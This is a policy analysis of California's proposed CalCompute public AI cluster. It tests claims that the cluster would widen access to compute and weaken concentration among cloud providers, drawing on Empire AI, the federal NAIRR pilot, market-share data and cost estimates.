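Teri Olle and Natalie Foster have argued that a public cluster would give computing power to people who cannot afford enough of it. They have also made the much stronger claim that it would weaken the companies that control the supply. Foster made both arguments in her January 2025 commentary for CalMatters, where she described CalCompute as "disrupting the lock tech giants have on this piece of technology".

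Neither of them set the argument out formally. Put together from Foster's article and from what Olle said when Economic Security California Action launched the campaign, it has four premises:

1. Advanced AI work needs more compute than universities and startups can afford.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply.
3. Their control affects what people build and study.
4. A public option would widen access and dilute the concentration.

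Access and market power need separate tests, because a state could have good reason to build a cluster that did nothing about market power.

### Who lacks computing power

Universities are short of computing power. Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Marketplace that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs, while the largest technology companies have hundreds of thousands. The gap is also growing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts their expected total for the year at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Some of this money pays for other things,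 such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

The case is weaker for startups. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, point out that young American companies can often raise private money. For example, Opentrons, which makes laboratory robots and AI software, raised $40 million in October 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). New York paid about the same for its newest public supercomputer. But investors expect a return, and Nagar and Eaves argue that people who produce open research or free software capture too little of its value to offer one.

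A public cluster would therefore matter more to a university laboratory or a nonprofit than to a startup with investors. The European Union's shared supercomputers are open to both groups. Companies can use them free of charge but must commit to publishing their results, so the public gets something back. California could adopt the same rule.

### Three large sellers and some new ones

The best public figures on the cloud market come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports its latest estimates, which appear here beside the spending plans that Fitzgerald collected:

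| | Cloud share, Q3 2025 | Cloud share, Q3 2026 | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $170 billion |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Not among the sellers listed | Not among the sellers listed | $135–145 billion |

The three companies that Foster named together have 61% of the cloud market. They had the same share in 2023, and it rose to 63% in 2025 before falling back, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Over those three years, quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion. Among the new sellers, SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, has 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave have 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and predicts mergers.

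Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. In cloud computing, the three largest sellers contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293, and the others that Haranas lists add about 65, for a total of about 1,360. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing is well below the threshold by this test.

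But the test does not fit the complaint very well. Synergy's figures cover all cloud infrastructure worldwide, including services that have nothing to do with AI, and they leave out the machines that companies keep for themselves. Meta, for example, spends heavily on compute but doesn't sell enough of it to make the list. Scarcity also gives sellers power that market shares don't measure, because a company with more orders than machines can choose whom to serve. Chittum reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

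The same difficulty was at issue in a 2024 dispute. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from that September, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal warned that an AI oligopoly would shut out innovative startups and then stop innovating itself. Sitaraman is a Vanderbilt law professor whom Foster cites as an expert on public options, and Pascal is a former White House official. Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, replied in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asking how anyone could see "little competition" in such a fierce race.

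The 2026 figures give some support to both views. Google gained three points of market share in a year and Amazon lost three, which is consistent with the race Lockwood describes. But most of the share moved between companies that can spend more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's arrival shows that a startup can become a supplier of compute, but only with more private funding than almost any startup can raise.

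### What companies leave unstudied

Most of the evidence that private control distorts research comes from researchers' own accounts. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing findings that could lead to regulation or lawsuits, comparing them to tobacco companies that knew about lung cancer. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that technology companies have spent billions choosing which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on improving veterans' benefits.

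Lockwood replies that companies large enough to build AI infrastructure do better when the public is healthy and well fed, so they have reason to work on disease and hunger. He also points out that much of the software behind AI, including PyTorch, a common tool for training models, is already open to everyone.

Empire AI, a cluster that New York's universities share, gives a more concrete idea of what companies leave out. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) describes ten of its projects. One studies a mutation that impairs brain development in about one baby in 6,000, and has no obvious commercial payoff. Another predicts how proteins change shape, but it builds on AlphaFold, a model from Google's AI laboratory, so companies clearly do some basic science. They are more likely to neglect research that has few paying customers or whose findings would embarrass them. Public GPUs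 would help with both kinds of research, but would not give researchers access to companies' secret models. Researchers would have to train their own and hope that the results carried over.

### Empire AI

New York is well ahead of California. Empire AI was a $400 million project when Foster wrote about it, and it now has more than $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital funding, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ. The rest comes from universities and philanthropists. Its first cluster, Alpha, opened at the University at Buffalo in October 2024. The second, Beta, cost about $40 million and opened in August 2026. In *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), the governor's office called Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

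Empire AI is still small by commercial standards. Columbia University's guide for its researchers, *Empire AI*, lists 192 GPUs in the Alpha system and 288 newer ones in Beta. Ten institutions share these 480 GPUs.

According to the guide, Empire AI also rations usage in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. Each institution gets 700,000 units a year, and a Columbia project can initially request up to 2,000, enough to run eight Beta GPUs for about five days. A unit costs 50 cents, of which Columbia pays half. Projects that use up their units can request more or wait in a free queue, where higher-priority work can interrupt them.

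Equal shares favour institutions that had little computing power before, but early use was less even. Of the 139 projects that HR&A Advisors counted by November 2025, 61 were at Columbia and Cornell, and 33 were at the state's two public university systems. Private universities that already had good facilities thus got much of the early benefit.

Alpha made a large difference for some researchers. Thomas Grant, who leads the protein project at Buffalo, previously had only a few GPUs. A round of training that would have taken him three months took a day or two on Alpha. He told HR&A Advisors that renting enough GPUs from Amazon or Google would have been difficult and expensive.

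The economic claims are much less certain. HR&A Advisors, which did the study for Friends of Empire AI, estimates that the project could add $266 million a year to the value of New York's research and development. The firm assumed that Empire AI's tools would raise productivity by 1.2 percentage points across about $22 billion of annual research spending in three industries. The 1.2 points come from a general study of AI in research, and nobody has measured such a gain from Empire AI.

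Empire AI has also been slow to build its permanent centre, which it promised for 2026 in an earlier press release. Officials did not break ground until November 19 of that year and now expect the centre to open in late summer 2028, according to UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026).

Delay is expensive because the hardware ages. HR&A Advisors puts Beta's cost at $42 million, or about $146,000 per GPU, including storage and other equipment. If the machines are busy 90% of the time, each GPU-hour costs about $3.70 in equipment alone if they last five years, and about $6.20 if they last three. Researchers pay $1 an hour at the standard rate, so public money and donations have to cover the rest and then pay for replacements. Older machines still keep some value. Alpha is still running, and Empire AI charges half as much for an hour on it.

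More chips also won't meet every researcher's needs. Empire AI isn't yet certified to hold identifiable patient records, so medical researchers who need those records can't use it, even when GPUs are free. Lockwood thinks the greatest shortage is of people, because government rarely matches private employers on pay or working culture. Any large cluster also burdens the local grid because it needs a lot of electricity. In July 2026 Hochul paused state permits for the largest new data centres but exempted those used mainly for research, including Empire AI. She evidently thought research justified a burden on the grid that business use might not.

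### The federal pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot programme, connects researchers with existing machines instead of building one cluster. Some of these machines are government supercomputers. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs, also donate cloud credits and other resources. Researchers apply for access project by project, and the programme is also open to teachers, students, nonprofits and some small businesses.

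In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves estimated the pilot's capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. That is roughly ten times as many GPUs as Empire AI has, though those in its Beta system are newer and faster. Nagar and Eaves judged the pilot's capacity too small for the country's researchers, let alone anyone else. Even at full theoretical speed, the pilot would need about 307 days to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold for SB 53's safety rules.

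NAIRR shows that a government can widen access quickly without building anything. But Hanna Hajishirzi, who works with the Allen Institute for AI, a NAIRR partner, told Marketplace that most federal supercomputers are not well suited to the newest AI work. She wants new public infrastructure and probably subsidies for commercial providers.

Sitaraman and Pascal say the NAIRR pilot is "not truly public", because it depends on the dominant companies for much of its compute. A company can stop donating compute, and researchers who learn on its cloud may later become its customers. NAIRR could therefore both widen access and strengthen the large companies.

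The federal government is moving closer to New York's model. In 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a programme of state and regional AI hubs, and Hochul's office says Empire AI inspired it. The hubs may eventually fund projects like CalCompute.

### An illustration: what $500 million would buy

Suppose California had a budget the size of Empire AI's and spent it all on one cluster. The equipment price below is Beta's, and the building price comes from Empire AI's new centre. *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center* (Obando, 2026) reports that the centre has a $74.5 million construction budget and will use up to five megawatts at first. The other figures are assumptions: each GPU draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the machines run for five years.

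| Cost per GPU | |
|---|---|
| GPU with its share of storage and other equipment | $146,000 |
| Share of the building ($74.5 million ÷ 2,500 GPUs) | $30,000 |
| Electricity for five years | $9,000 |
| Total | $185,000 |

$500 million buys about 2,700 GPUs at $185,000 each, with nothing left for staff. This is nine times as many as a university with 300 GPUs has, but less than 1% of what a company with 300,000 has. Halving the equipment price would raise the number to about 4,500, still only 1.5% of the company's total.

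If ten universities divided the cluster's GPUs equally, each would get 270, about as many as a well-equipped university already has. If they shared them, they could give a single project a thousand GPUs for a week, which none of them could do alone. The four largest spenders invest $500 million about every five hours.

### Whether a small cluster can weaken large companies

To win just 1% of the cloud market, a public provider would have to sell about $1.7 billion of services every quarter, more than three times Empire AI's total funding. Foster answers that CalCompute would complement private providers. This is a good reply to the objection that a small cluster is useless, since Grant's research sped up without any loss to Amazon. But it concedes most of the claim about concentration, because a cluster that takes no business from private companies doesn't reduce their power.

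Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public system would add competition even if only the government used it, because officials could do the work themselves when private offers were poor. Even a small system might therefore help the government refuse a bad price.

But CalCompute would give users leverage over private providers only if it had room for them. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened, and CalCompute would choose its users too. A startup that it turned away would have no more leverage over Amazon than before. The bargaining argument works best for the state's own purchases, because the state could reserve space for itself. Empire AI and NAIRR do not show whether it works for anyone else, because Empire AI does not serve startups and NAIRR gets much of its compute from the companies whose power is in question. Testing this would require a public provider that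 sold to ordinary businesses, and evidence that private prices or terms improved as a result.

A state cluster would also do little about concentration among chip suppliers. Beta runs on Nvidia's chips, and CalCompute would probably have to buy from Nvidia too. Owning the machines would free users from the prices and terms of the three cloud companies Foster complains about, but the state would still face Nvidia's.

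For this reason, Sitaraman and Pascal want to regulate the AI industry like a public utility as well as provide public computing. One rule would require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers without favouritism. Another could stop a company from owning businesses at more than one of these levels. They compare this to the old ban on railways owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, since a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival mines.

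Lockwood finds the comparison with coal and railways weak, because each of those has many other uses, while an AI data centre is useless without chips and models. He also warns that AI companies could move to countries without such rules. That threat is more convincing for a laboratory that trains models than for a cloud company that wants to sell to Californians. Lockwood also asks whether antitrust law already covers the problem. Federal antitrust law, unlike California's, applies to a single dominant firm.

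Rules on fair dealing could help customers who never got a place on a public cluster, and such rules would require no chips. But SB 53 revived the plan for a cluster without the pricing rules that had been dropped from SB 1047.
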